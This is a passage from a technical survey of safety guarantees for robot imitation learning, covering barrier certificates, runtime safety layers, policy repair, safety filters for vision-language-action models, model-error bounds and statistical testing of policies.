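In most cases the penalty made imitation more accurate, and it helped most when the expert was most stable, but a penalty does not produce a certificate. In a separate test on a linear system, enforcing stability made a measurable difference only when the expert was close to unstable and data were scarce. Tu and colleagues therefore did not enforce stability when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom. The robot fell less often when it imitated slower, more stable walking.

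### Rewarding a temporal-logic formula

Manganaris and colleagues point out that certificates usually prove only that a system stays in a set or converges. They don't directly cover a rule such as "slow down in this area before going to the goal". Signal temporal logic can express such rules, and a training algorithm can try to increase its robustness score.

Leung and Pavone (2022) combine this score with imitation in *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their loss for a run with robustness ρ is −ρ if the run violates the formula and −0.01ρ if the run satisfies it. They average this loss over many runs and add a weighted imitation error.

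A low loss does not prove that the formula holds. A run that satisfies the formula by a margin of 1 lowers the total loss by 0.01, which cancels the penalty for a run that violates it by 0.01. The average also covers only sampled starting states and environments. Leung and Pavone search for violations and retrain on them, but they state that this gives no guarantee.

In the main test, a simulated car had to stay in one area at low speed for four seconds, then drive to a goal, while avoiding an obstacle. A person provided 32 demonstrations. Without the imitation term, the car always passed to the right of the obstacle and missed the first area whenever that area was on the left. With the term, the car could pass on either side, so imitation helped it satisfy the formula.

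The trained network satisfied the formula in 91 of 100 random trials. This rose to 100% when the program also predicted violations during a run and adjusted the network to avoid them. With only 100 trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. The next section covers methods that correct actions during a run, some of which use barrier functions.

### Verifying larger networks

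A training loss can serve as a proof if it bounds the worst case over whole regions instead of averaging over samples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a neural barrier function this way. At each training step, the algorithm computes a set that contains every value the network can produce on a region. When the loss reaches zero, the barrier conditions hold everywhere and no separate check is needed. Computing time grows polynomially, and the method outperformed earlier ones on most benchmarks, especially high-dimensional ones.

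The more common approach is to train first and verify afterwards. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) lists several projects that train a policy and a Lyapunov function together, then check the pair with a logic solver, integer programming or a neural-network verifier.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) divide the states into small regions and compute linear upper and lower bounds on the barrier function and its slope in each one. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether the barrier condition holds, the algorithm splits the region and tries again. On two benchmarks, verification took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for a logic solver. Verifying the largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and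 128 neurons, took 145 seconds.

The difficulty of the system mattered more than the size of the network. A network with two layers of 64 neurons needed 1,432 regions on one benchmark and about 3 million on another, where verification took 36 minutes.

These tests did not involve imitation policies. They checked that some safe action exists in every state, not that a particular policy chooses it. The bounds also work when a neural network describes part of the system, so in principle a designer could use them to check a cloned policy. The imitation methods have been tested on the following systems:

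| Method | Largest system tested | Proof for that system |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | car model with 4 state variables | valid if the final weights pass the inequality |
| Vu and colleagues | small physical car, modelled with 4 state variables | needs tighter bounds or a linear steering term |
| Cosner and colleagues | simulated car with 3 state variables, steered from images | reserves probably too small |
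| Abyaneh and colleagues | position and orientation of a robot arm's hand | convergence only, after two corrections |
| Tu and colleagues | simulated walking robot with 18 degrees of freedom | none |

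## Correcting unsafe actions while the policy runs

Most of the certificates in the previous section cover small systems, and large imitation policies usually have none. A safety layer, also called a shield or safety filter, can still make such a policy safe by checking each action before the robot carries it out. It leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces the rest with safe ones. The proof then concerns only the layer, so the policy can be any neural network.

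### Why every action needs a fallback

The simplest check is whether an action leads to an unsafe state at the next step. Consider again a car that travels at 10 metres per second, needs 10 metres to stop and cannot steer away. A tree is 14 metres ahead, and the policy chooses an action every half second. If the car keeps its speed, it will be 9 metres from the tree at the next step. The action passes the check because the car will not have crashed by then, but no later action can prevent the crash.

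*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) therefore counts an action as safe only if some way of continuing afterwards, called the fallback, avoids every unsafe state whatever other road users do. In the example, braking is safe because the car stops 4 metres from the tree, and keeping its speed is unsafe.

With this definition, the layer can keep the robot safe at every step:

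1. At the start, the layer knows at least one safe action and a fallback that follows it.
2. If the policy proposes a safe action, the layer allows it and stores its fallback. If the proposal is unsafe, the layer uses a safe action instead and stores the fallback for that one.
3. If the layer finds no safe action at some later step, it carries out the next action of the stored fallback.

The fallback must also end in a state where the robot can remain safe, such as a standstill. A layer that checked only the next second would let the car keep its speed 14 metres from the tree, because half a second of driving followed by half a second of braking covers only 9.4 metres.

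A layer of this kind bans all unsafe actions, so it cannot make use of a permitted violation probability. In the two-corridor example, it always sends the robot through the safe corridor, even if the limit on that probability is 10%. If the expert sometimes takes the hazardous corridor, the robot may therefore imitate the expert less closely than the limit allows.

### Computing the safe actions

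An acceleration or steering angle can take infinitely many values, so the layer cannot check each one. Geiger and Straehle divide the possible actions into a grid of boxes and compute a safety margin for the action at the centre of each box. The margin is the vehicle's smallest distance to any obstacle, in the worst case, if it takes that action and then follows the best fallback. If changing the action by one unit changes the margin by at most L, a margin of m at the centre proves that every action within m/L of the centre is safe.

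L can be very large. If each step can magnify differences between states by a factor of 1.1, then L grows by a factor of about 117 over 50 steps, and the boxes have to be correspondingly small. For linear systems with a convex measure of safety, checking the corners of each box is enough.

The layer keeps any action in a safe box. It shifts and rescales each unsafe box onto the nearest safe one. Training with a GAIL-style discriminator requires the probability density of the final action. This density is the sum of the contributions from all the boxes that the layer maps to that action. Moving each unsafe action to the nearest safe action would pile many actions onto the boundary of the safe set, where the density would be infinite.

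### Adding the layer during training or afterwards

A designer can train an ordinary imitator and add the safety layer after training. Training then takes much less computation, and the resulting policy is just as safe. However, Geiger and Straehle prove that this policy can imitate the expert much less well than one trained with the layer.

They compare the share of the T steps that each policy spends on each state-action pair, and call the total variation distance between the imitator's shares and the expert's ε. Each state has a cost, with a maximum of c. If training includes the layer and the resulting policy is within ε of the expert, the bound follows in three steps:

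1. A policy's expected total cost is T times its average cost per step.
2. The absolute differences between the two policies' shares add up to at most 2ε.
3. Their total costs therefore differ by at most 2εTc.

If the policy is trained without the layer, only the uncorrected policy is known to be within ε of the expert. Adding the layer afterwards changes which states the policy visits. Geiger and Straehle construct a task in which the corrected policy's extra cost is at least a constant times min(εT², T) · c. For ε = 0.001, T = 100 and c = 1, the first bound is 0.2, while this lower bound is 10 times the constant.

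The task has four states. In state 1, a car follows another at a constant speed and distance, and the expert always stays there.

1. At each step, the imitator has a small probability δ of accelerating by mistake, which takes it to state 2.
2. Without the layer, its momentum carries it into state 3, where it is too close to the car in front. It has learned to return from there to state 1.
3. With the layer, it cannot enter state 3. The only safe action is to move onto the side strip, which is state 4.
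4. The imitator never visited the side strip in training and has not learned how to leave it, so it stays there for the rest of the run.

In the proof, δ is ε/4, or 0.00025 here. If every step outside state 1 has a cost of 1, the uncorrected imitator has an expected cost of about 0.075 over 100 steps, because it soon recovers from each mistake. Adding the layer raises this to about 1.2, which is well below 10 because of the unspecified constant, but six times the bound for training with the layer. Over 1,000 steps, the expected cost with the added layer is about 115, while the bound for training with the layer is 2.

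The cost grows with T² because a longer run gives the imitator more chances to make a mistake and more time to spend on the side strip afterwards. If training includes the layer, time on the side strip counts as a failure to match the expert, so the imitator can learn either to avoid accelerating or to return to its lane.

The comparison assumes that both kinds of training reach the same ε. This may not hold, since Geiger and Straehle note that the layer can make adversarial training less stable. They also assume that the expert is always safe and that the layer changes only actions the expert never takes. For other tasks that meet these assumptions, they prove an upper bound of 4εT²c/ν, where ν is the smallest share of time that the expert spends in any state it visits. With ν = 0.01 and the other numbers as before, the bound is 4,000, which is 40 times the maximum possible total cost of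 100.

### The highway experiment

Geiger and Straehle tested both options on highD, a dataset of car movements that drones recorded above German highways. They used about 1,500 recordings of roughly 20 seconds each. In each test, a learned policy replaced one driver while the other cars repeated their recorded movements. The layer's fallbacks were emergency braking and evasive manoeuvres. The displacement error is the average distance between the policy's position and the recorded driver's over four seconds. These are the results for policies that draw their actions from a Gaussian distribution:

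| Method | Average displacement error | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, no safety constraint | 0.47 | 13% |
| GAIL with penalties for collisions | 0.48 | 22% |
| Layer in training and use | 0.59 | 0% |
| Layer added after training | 0.60 | 0% |

The safety layer prevented all crashes but increased the displacement error by about a quarter. Penalties did not reduce crashes, and Geiger and Straehle suggest the small dataset may be the reason.

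Training with the layer showed barely any of the predicted advantage over adding it afterwards. The version that checks the corners of each box had the error of 0.59, but its safety proof does not strictly cover this task. The version with a complete proof had an error of 0.60, the same as when the layer was added after training. With a more flexible distribution of actions, the two versions trained with the layer had errors of 0.58 and 0.57, compared with 0.59 when the layer was added afterwards. The theorem predicts that the advantage grows with the length of the run, so four seconds may be too short to show it.

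The absence of crashes also depends on how the experiment was set up:

- The layer knew the car's dynamics exactly, because it used the same simple model as the simulation.
- It knew the maximum speed and acceleration of the other vehicles.
- The experiment ignored vehicles behind the policy's car, on the grounds that their drivers would be to blame for a rear-end collision.
- Geiger and Straehle removed initially unsafe states from the tests of every method.

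Computing the safe actions took about 1.5 seconds on a standard processor, which is too slow for a real car. Geiger and Straehle expect parallel computing to reduce that time substantially.

Training with a layer can also make a policy dependent on it. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports this for reinforcement learning with a barrier-function layer. Policies trained with the layer but no safety reward did well while the layer was active and much worse without it. Policies trained with both did well even after the layer was removed.

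### Repairing the policy

If a layer intervenes often, the robot may move jerkily and perform its task worse. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) retrain the policy on the layer's corrections so that it needs fewer of them. Their layer uses a model to search for a sequence of actions that stays safe for a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that the search may find none, in which case the model predicts that a violation is inevitable.

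They bound the extra cost of the interventions over H steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, by

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run. The last two terms are unnecessary. Until the first intervention, the corrected run is identical to the original policy's run, and afterwards it can cost at most H more, so the extra cost is at most ε₁H. This also explains the quadratic growth in Geiger and Straehle's example. If each step has a probability δ of leading to an intervention, ε₁ is at most δH, and the extra cost is at most δH².

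The simpler of their two repair methods runs the policy with the layer, adds all the resulting states and actions to the training data, retrains the policy, and repeats until the layer no longer intervenes. It resembles DAgger, with the layer correcting the policy in place of an expert. But the repaired policy can also copy the layer's clumsy driving.

The second method starts from the safe runs that the first one produces. It adjusts each run to bring its actions closer to what the original policy would have done, while keeping it within the safety limits. It then trains the policy on the adjusted runs and applies the simpler repair again if necessary.

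Zhou and colleagues first tested this on a mountain car with a speed limit at the top of the hill. The original policy, trained by reinforcement learning, took 83.8 steps on average and broke the limit. Simple repair increased the average to 89.3 steps. The second method increased it to only 84.9, and its policy met the limit without any interventions.

They also cloned a policy from a person driving a simulated car at 8 metres per second. They tested it on a roundabout with a patch of ice, where the car had to return to its lane within five seconds of leaving.

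| Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 |
| Original | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Original with safety layer | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Simple repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Repair close to the original | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 |

On the ice, the original policy slid out of its lane and did not return in time. The other three policies met the requirement, and the one from the second repair method drove most like the original. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the policy from the simple repair briefly cut across the inner edge of the lane, while the other repaired policy stayed in its lane.

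Repair also saves computing time. The neural network took 0.0003 seconds to choose an action, and the layer took 0.39 seconds, 13 times the interval between actions. However, a repaired policy has no proof of safety. Repair stops when the layer does not intervene in a batch of runs, and the driving test used batches of 10. Ten runs without an intervention show, at 95% confidence, only that the policy needs the layer in at most 26% of runs. A designer who needs a guarantee therefore has to keep the layer.

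### Layers for large robot policies

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They learn largely by imitation and are too big for the verification methods in the previous section. Recent projects therefore add a safety layer to a trained model. Many of these layers replace an unsafe action with the nearest one that meets a barrier condition.

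*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to π0.5, a VLA model for robot arms. A second model, which interprets images and text, identifies the object most likely to be in the way. An object detector then finds it in the image, and depth cameras measure its position. The layer encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the robot's gripper in another, and the barrier function measures the separation between them. Solving for the safe action takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

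This layer locates the obstacle only once, at the start of each run. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks every object and uses signals inside the VLA model to tell which one the robot is reaching for. Its layer treats all the others as obstacles. When obstacles moved, a layer with a fixed estimate of their positions reduced collisions only from 76% of runs to 71%, while one that kept updating the estimate reduced them to 27%. When obstacles stayed still, the fixed estimate did better, with collisions in 21% of runs compared with 27%, but that layer had received the obstacle's exact initial position from the simulator.

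*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) also protects the wrist and forearm, which can hit an object even when the gripper avoids it. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) uses a layer that slows the robot down or stops it without changing its path, and tests it on diffusion policies and a small VLA model in tasks alongside people, such as sorting blocks while a person picks up others.

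| Test | Task success without layer | Task success with layer | Unsafe runs without layer | Unsafe runs with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulation, still obstacles | 57.8% | 67.5% | 82.9% | 31.1% |
| Park and colleagues, simulation, moving obstacles | 69.4% | 69.1% | 76.3% | 26.9% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, simulation, still and moving obstacles | 62.9% | 61.4% | 65.6% | 27.3% |
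| Agarwal and Raghunathan, real arm | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Römer and colleagues, real arm | 79% | 80% | 100% | 0% |

The rows use different definitions of "unsafe". Agarwal and Raghunathan count a simulated run as unsafe if the obstacle moves more than 1 millimetre from where it should be, even if the robot never touches it. If only contact with the robot is counted, the layer reduced unsafe runs from 53.9% to 13.2%. Römer and colleagues count any violation of a safety rule, such as moving when the robot could reach a person before stopping.

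The layer improved task success in Hu and colleagues' tests because a robot that knocks over an obstacle may block its own access to the target. Task success includes runs in which the robot completed the task after a collision. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulations, overall success fell slightly, but the share of runs that succeeded without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%.

### Corrections that lead the robot off course

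A correction can prevent a collision but leave the robot in a state that the policy has never seen, as in the four-state example. Hu and colleagues observed that their layer pushed the arm higher than it had usually been in training, and the policy then sometimes moved erratically and failed to return to the task. Success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with still obstacles, the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but failed at the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when several parts of the arm were guarded.

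Römer and colleagues' layer avoids this problem by keeping the robot on the policy's intended path. The policy predicts several actions at once, and the layer turns them into a smooth path. Each safety check tests whether the robot can follow the path a little further and then brake to a stop without violating a safety rule. If not, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so slowing the robot does not produce inputs unlike those in the training data.

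On the block-sorting task, the policy succeeded in 80% of runs with this layer and in 43% with a barrier-function layer. In simulation, the averages were about 70% and 4%. However, success without any safety layer fell from 91% to 70% when Römer and colleagues converted the policy's actions into paths for the robot's joints. Braking also cannot take the robot around an obstacle that stays in its way.

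For stationary obstacles, *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds a route around the obstacle and back to the policy's path. The barrier condition remains a strict limit, and the route only influences the choice among actions that meet it. Compared with Hu and colleagues' layer, this raised the share of runs that succeeded without a collision from 47.2% to 49.7%, a gain of only eight runs out of 320. The share fell on one of the four groups of tasks.

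*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier condition while the model generates its actions, instead of correcting each finished action. On the same benchmark, the robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs and completed the task in 81.6%, which was better than correcting single actions.

A layer can also keep the policy in familiar states. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) estimate the region where the goal is visible and the policy's vision system can recognise it, and steer the robot back before it leaves this region. On a real arm, this raised one diffusion policy's success rate from 55–62% to 85–87%. The paper's "execution guarantee" is about completing the task and does not rule out collisions. The printed correction formula also has the wrong sign, so at the edge of the region it would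 prevent the robot from moving back in.

### Guarantees that depend on cameras

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system identifies the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. In their simulations, the robot still caused a collision in 31.1% of runs. They attribute most of these collisions to perception errors, and some to parts of the arm that the layer does not protect.

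Agarwal and Raghunathan measured the effect of perception by replacing camera estimates with exact values from the simulator. In these tests, the obstacle moved 300 millimetres during each run.

| Information about the obstacle | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No safety layer | 46.0% |
| Camera estimate from the start of the run | 30.3% |
| Camera estimate, updated during the run | 22.4% |
| Camera estimate of the shape, exact motion | 20.2% |
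| Exact shape and motion | 18.4% |

Collisions still occurred in 18.4% of runs with perfect information, so better cameras alone would not make the guarantee hold. The proof assumes a still obstacle, continuous control and an exact model of how the arm moves, but the real system updates its commands only at intervals and approximates the movement of the arm's links. If no action satisfies the barrier conditions, the system carries out the policy's original action. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result.

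Park, Zhang and colleagues' layer triggers an emergency stop when it finds no safe action. This prevents the robot from moving into an obstacle, but a moving obstacle can still hit the stationary robot.

Römer and colleagues' layer checks the path using separate measurements of people and objects, so its guarantee does not depend on how the policy interprets its camera images. The guarantee requires known limits on the error in those measurements, on how fast people and objects can move, and on how far the robot can stray from its planned path. A learned detector could supply the measurements only if someone could establish a limit on its errors, and there is no useful limit for a detector that sometimes misses a person entirely.

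Other safety layers learn the safe set from images, which helps with hazards that are hard to describe geometrically. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports that such a layer made a weak diffusion policy safer without hindering a strong one. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a diffusion policy trained on safe and unsafe demonstrations was safe in only 41% of runs without a safety layer. A learned barrier function kept the robot safe with corrections 45% smaller on average than those of a layer that intervenes only at the last moment. These methods train a neural network on labelled examples to represent the safe set, so proving that the robot stays inside the learned set does not prove that it stays safe in the real world.

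## Where the guarantees fail and how to find out

A robot can be unsafe even when its proof of safety is correct. The model may have the wrong probabilities, the formula may permit the accident it was meant to prevent, or the robot may infer the wrong state from its cameras. A designer can test for many of these failures before relying on the proof.

### How model errors add up

Suppose the model's distribution over next states is within δ of the true one in total variation distance for every state and action. The coupling argument used earlier for imitation errors then bounds the error in the computed violation probability, this time by comparing the same policy in the model and the real system.

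1. While the two runs are in the same state, they can share the same action.
2. The two distributions over next states then overlap by at least 1 − δ, so both runs can move to the same next state with at least that probability.
3. The runs therefore stay together for k steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵏ.
4. Two runs that stay together either both break the specification or both satisfy it.

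The real violation probability over k steps therefore differs from the computed one by at most

1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ ≤ kδ

*On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) proves the tighter bound on the left. The paper measures distance on a scale from 0 to 2, so its values are twice δ.

In the cart-and-pole task, k is 200, and the policy that CEGAL learned with a 10% limit had a computed violation probability of 7.2%. If δ is 0.001, the true probability could be as high as 27.2%, or 25.3% by the tighter bound. It is guaranteed to stay below 10% only if δ is at most about 0.00014.

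By Hoeffding's inequality, about 94 million trials of an action are enough to estimate one transition probability to within 0.00014 with 95% confidence. If a transition never occurs in 21,400 trials, the designer can be 95% confident that its probability is below 0.00014. Both trial counts are for a single action in a single state.

Some systems reach this worst-case bound, such as a robot that never falls in the model but in reality falls with probability δ at each step. An error matters less where all the possible next states are about equally dangerous. For a specification without a time limit, k is unlimited and the bound rises to 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that, in a standard framework, finite data cannot give statistical guarantees for such specifications.

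Model errors also affect closeness to the expert. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove an exact worst-case bound for discounted sums. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the expectation of a single feature can be off by 9.0, almost all of Zhou and Li's tolerance of 10. The older linear bound gives 9.9. At δ = 0.05, Lobel and Parr's bound gives 83, while the linear bound gives 495, even though the expectation can't exceed 100.

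The simplest check is to run the policy and count violations. The 5,000 simulator runs that Zhou and Li used to count steps would have been enough to measure a violation rate of 7.2% to within about 0.7 percentage points. Even close agreement between the measured rate and the model's prediction would have validated the model only for that policy, because another policy may visit states where the model is less accurate.

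A finite model of a cart also has to treat many slightly different positions, speeds and angles as one state. The cart's next state then depends on details the model leaves out, so no single set of transition probabilities is correct. Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a finite model faithfully represents a robot's environment.

### Checking a range of models

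An interval model gives each transition probability a range, as Volk and colleagues did for their die. The model checker then computes the highest violation probability those ranges allow.

Suppose the delivery robot moves slowly, and each of its estimated probabilities could be off by 0.01. Its chance of falling at each step is then between 0.01 and 0.03, and its chance of docking is between 0.07 and 0.09. In the worst case, it eventually falls with probability 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.07) = 0.3, so the designer can guarantee a 30% limit but not a 20% one.

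Larger models require robust value iteration. The algorithm starts with a rough estimate of each state's risk. It then gives the most dangerous next states as much probability as the ranges allow, recalculates the risks, and repeats both steps until the risks stop changing.

This caution can make the policy worse. Suppose the designer has less data on slow movement, so its estimated probabilities could be off by 0.02. The worst-case probability of falling is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06) = 0.4. For fast movement, with errors of at most 0.01, it is 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.19), or about 0.37, so the robust policy moves fast. If the original estimates were right, it falls in 33% of runs instead of 20%.

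*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) tested policies computed from ranges and from single estimates. Policies computed from single estimates were particularly likely to perform worse than predicted. Those computed from ranges generally performed at least as well as predicted, and with enough data, using ranges also produced the best policy.

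A guarantee for the whole model requires all the ranges to be correct at once. As printed, Suilen and colleagues' formula divides the width of each range by the number of transitions, which would make the ranges narrower in larger models. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) correctly divides the permitted error rate instead. With 1,000 transitions and a 1% error rate, this makes each range about 1.5 times as wide as for a single transition.

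Schnitzer and colleagues also show how much a designer can gain from knowing that several probabilities have a common cause. In one task, a Mars rover communicates over unreliable satellite channels. Its chance of success at each position depends in a known way on a few unknown reliabilities, so data from one position also help estimate the others. The table shows what 100,000 recorded runs could establish, with 99.9% confidence, about the policy that is best in the true model.

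| Task | Separate range for each probability | Ranges linked by common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, probability of success | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft, probability of success | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Betting game, expected reward | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |

With separate ranges, the rover's guarantee was worthless, although its policy succeeds about half the time. The linked ranges depend on the assumed structure being right. A mistake in the structure can sometimes be detected from the data, because a wrong structure may leave no set of reliabilities that fits all the ranges. If the structure is right, the probability that no set fits is at most 0.1%.

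Expert demonstrations are a poor source of data for an interval model. If the expert never takes an action in some state, the probability of each possible result of that action can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The checker must then assume the worst case, so the only policies it can certify may be close copies of the expert. To get a safer policy than the expert's, a designer usually needs other data.

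Suilen and colleagues also assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible. If the model wrongly omits one, its probability in the model stays at exactly 0, and the ranges do not cover its true probability. Recording that transition even once reveals the error.

### Rules that permit the harm

The safest policy for Zhou and Li's cart satisfies the rule by letting the pole fall near the centre of the track. Manganaris and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot that must periodically return to its charging station can satisfy the rule by never leaving.

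Rules can also leave out situations that occur in practice. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the software's design had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. A proof that covered only pedestrians at crosswalks would not have applied to her. Geiger and Straehle's highway experiment also ignored cars behind the one the policy was driving, so a policy that caused rear-end collisions by braking too hard could still have had a perfect record.

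A designer can look for such errors by computing extreme policies and watching what they do. Good choices include the safest policy and the one that performs the task worst while still meeting the specification. The designer can also test the formula on recorded accidents, all of which it should classify as violations. These checks work only for hazards that somebody has thought of or recorded. Learning the rule from demonstrations does not remove this limit, since safe demonstrations may not show a hazard that the expert had no reason to approach.

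### Misread states

A proof that a policy acts safely in every state does not guarantee safety if the policy receives the wrong state. The car in Tempe, for example, detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

The coupling argument also applies to perception. Until the first misreading, a robot with imperfect sensors behaves exactly like one with perfect sensors. Misreadings can therefore raise the violation probability by at most the probability that a run contains one. Clustered misreadings affect fewer runs than the same number of independent ones, so a designer should count affected runs rather than affected camera images.

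Many controllers can tolerate small errors. The cart on the platform from the section on certificates uses the action u = −0.075x. If its measured offset is wrong by e, its next offset is 0.95x − 0.15e, so it stays on the platform as long as the error is at most a third of a metre. Such a guarantee, like the one for Römer and colleagues' safety layer, requires a known limit on the error.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews the safety of world models, which predict the consequences of actions. It concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. If the system keeps learning, these errors can persist through later updates.

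A monitor can watch for unfamiliar states while the robot is running and stop the robot so that a person can intervene. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have used such monitors on real one-armed and two-armed robots. Monitors work with large policies but give weaker guarantees than a proof made in advance. A monitor that uses the same cameras as the policy may miss the same things.

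### Turning a network into a decision tree

Even with a correct model and specification, someone still has to verify the policy, which is difficult when it is a large neural network. One approach is to replace the network with a simpler policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this with an algorithm called VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate the network. The tree chooses an action by comparing state variables with thresholds.

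VIPER is a version of DAgger with the network as the expert:

1. Run the network in the first round and the latest tree in later rounds. Record what the network would do in each state along the way.
2. Add these examples to the earlier ones. Draw a training sample from them, giving each state a weight equal to the most reward that a wrong action could lose there.
3. Train a new tree on the sample and return to step 1. At the end, keep the tree that performs best in tests.

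The weights let the tree ignore states where the choice of action hardly matters. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to get a perfect score in the video game Pong, while ordinary DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

Bastani and colleagues also extracted a tree with 31 nodes for a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. The tree played perfectly in tests. They then tried to prove that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within a fixed number of steps. The ball would then keep returning, so the tree would never lose. But the solver found a counterexample near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. After they either added one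 node to the tree or made the paddle slightly longer, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

On the cart-pole task, a decision tree with only three nodes achieved a perfect score over 200 steps. The safety proof took 1.5 seconds, but it covered only the first ten steps and used a linear approximation of the dynamics.

These proofs apply to the tree, so the robot has to use the tree instead of the network, which can reduce performance on harder tasks. For a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned 96% of the network's reward, and Bastani and colleagues do not report a safety proof for it. Their trees for Pong take the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, so the proof does not cover image recognition.

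### Following all possible runs at once

Reachability analysis can verify a neural network directly. Starting from a set of initial states, it computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two steps, and so on. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps computed.

The computed sets are usually larger than necessary, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose the cart's offset x is between −0.5 and 0.5 metres and its controller sets u = −0.075x, so u is between −0.0375 and 0.0375. A simple analysis that treats x and u as unrelated puts the next offset, 1.1x + 2u, between −0.625 and 0.625. The computed range grows by 25% at each step, even though the actual offset shrinks by 5%. After four steps the computed range extends beyond the edge of the platform, and the analysis can no longer prove that the cart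 is safe.

Newer tools reduce this problem by tracking how the action depends on the state. But Manganaris and colleagues report that these methods need accurate models without randomness, and that researchers have demonstrated them mostly on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Another approach solves an equation on a grid of states, which requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Many verification tools work only on shallow or moderately deep networks. Most current tools cannot analyse transformers or diffusion policies, though work on these has begun.

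### What clean test runs show

A designer who cannot verify the policy can still test it, much as Roy and Huang test a learned formula on 299 random runs. If a policy had a 1% violation probability, the chance of no violations in 299 independent runs would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%, so 299 runs without a violation are enough to rule out a violation probability of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

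| Violation probability to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one of the 299 runs has a violation, the 1% result no longer holds. A designer who wants to allow for one violation has to plan 473 runs from the start.

Choosing among several policies also weakens the evidence. Suppose a designer tests 20 policies with 299 runs each, and each policy has a 1% chance of a violation per run. The chance that at least one policy shows no violations is about 64%. The designer should therefore choose a policy first and then test it on new runs.

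The result also covers only conditions like those in the test. If a drone makes 299 flights on ten days, the test samples only ten days of weather. Even if every flight is safe, the designer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of days have weather that would cause a violation.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, treat these two kinds of uncertainty separately. They set aside some environments for testing and use recorded runs to compute a lower bound on the policy's performance in each. They then use these bounds to derive a limit on the probability that the policy does worse than a stated level in a new environment. A designer can guarantee better performance by discarding the worst test environments, but this raises the risk of falling short of the guarantee. The method works for any policy, so it could certify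 one learned by imitation.

### A guarantee for imitation in new environments

Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, build a statistical guarantee into the training of an imitator. They first use demonstrations to learn a distribution over policies, P₀, from which the robot draws a policy for each run. They then adjust this distribution in N new environments, which gives a distribution P. If the cost of a run is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, a standard result called a PAC-Bayes bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

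violation probability in new environments ≤ average in the N environments + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N ]

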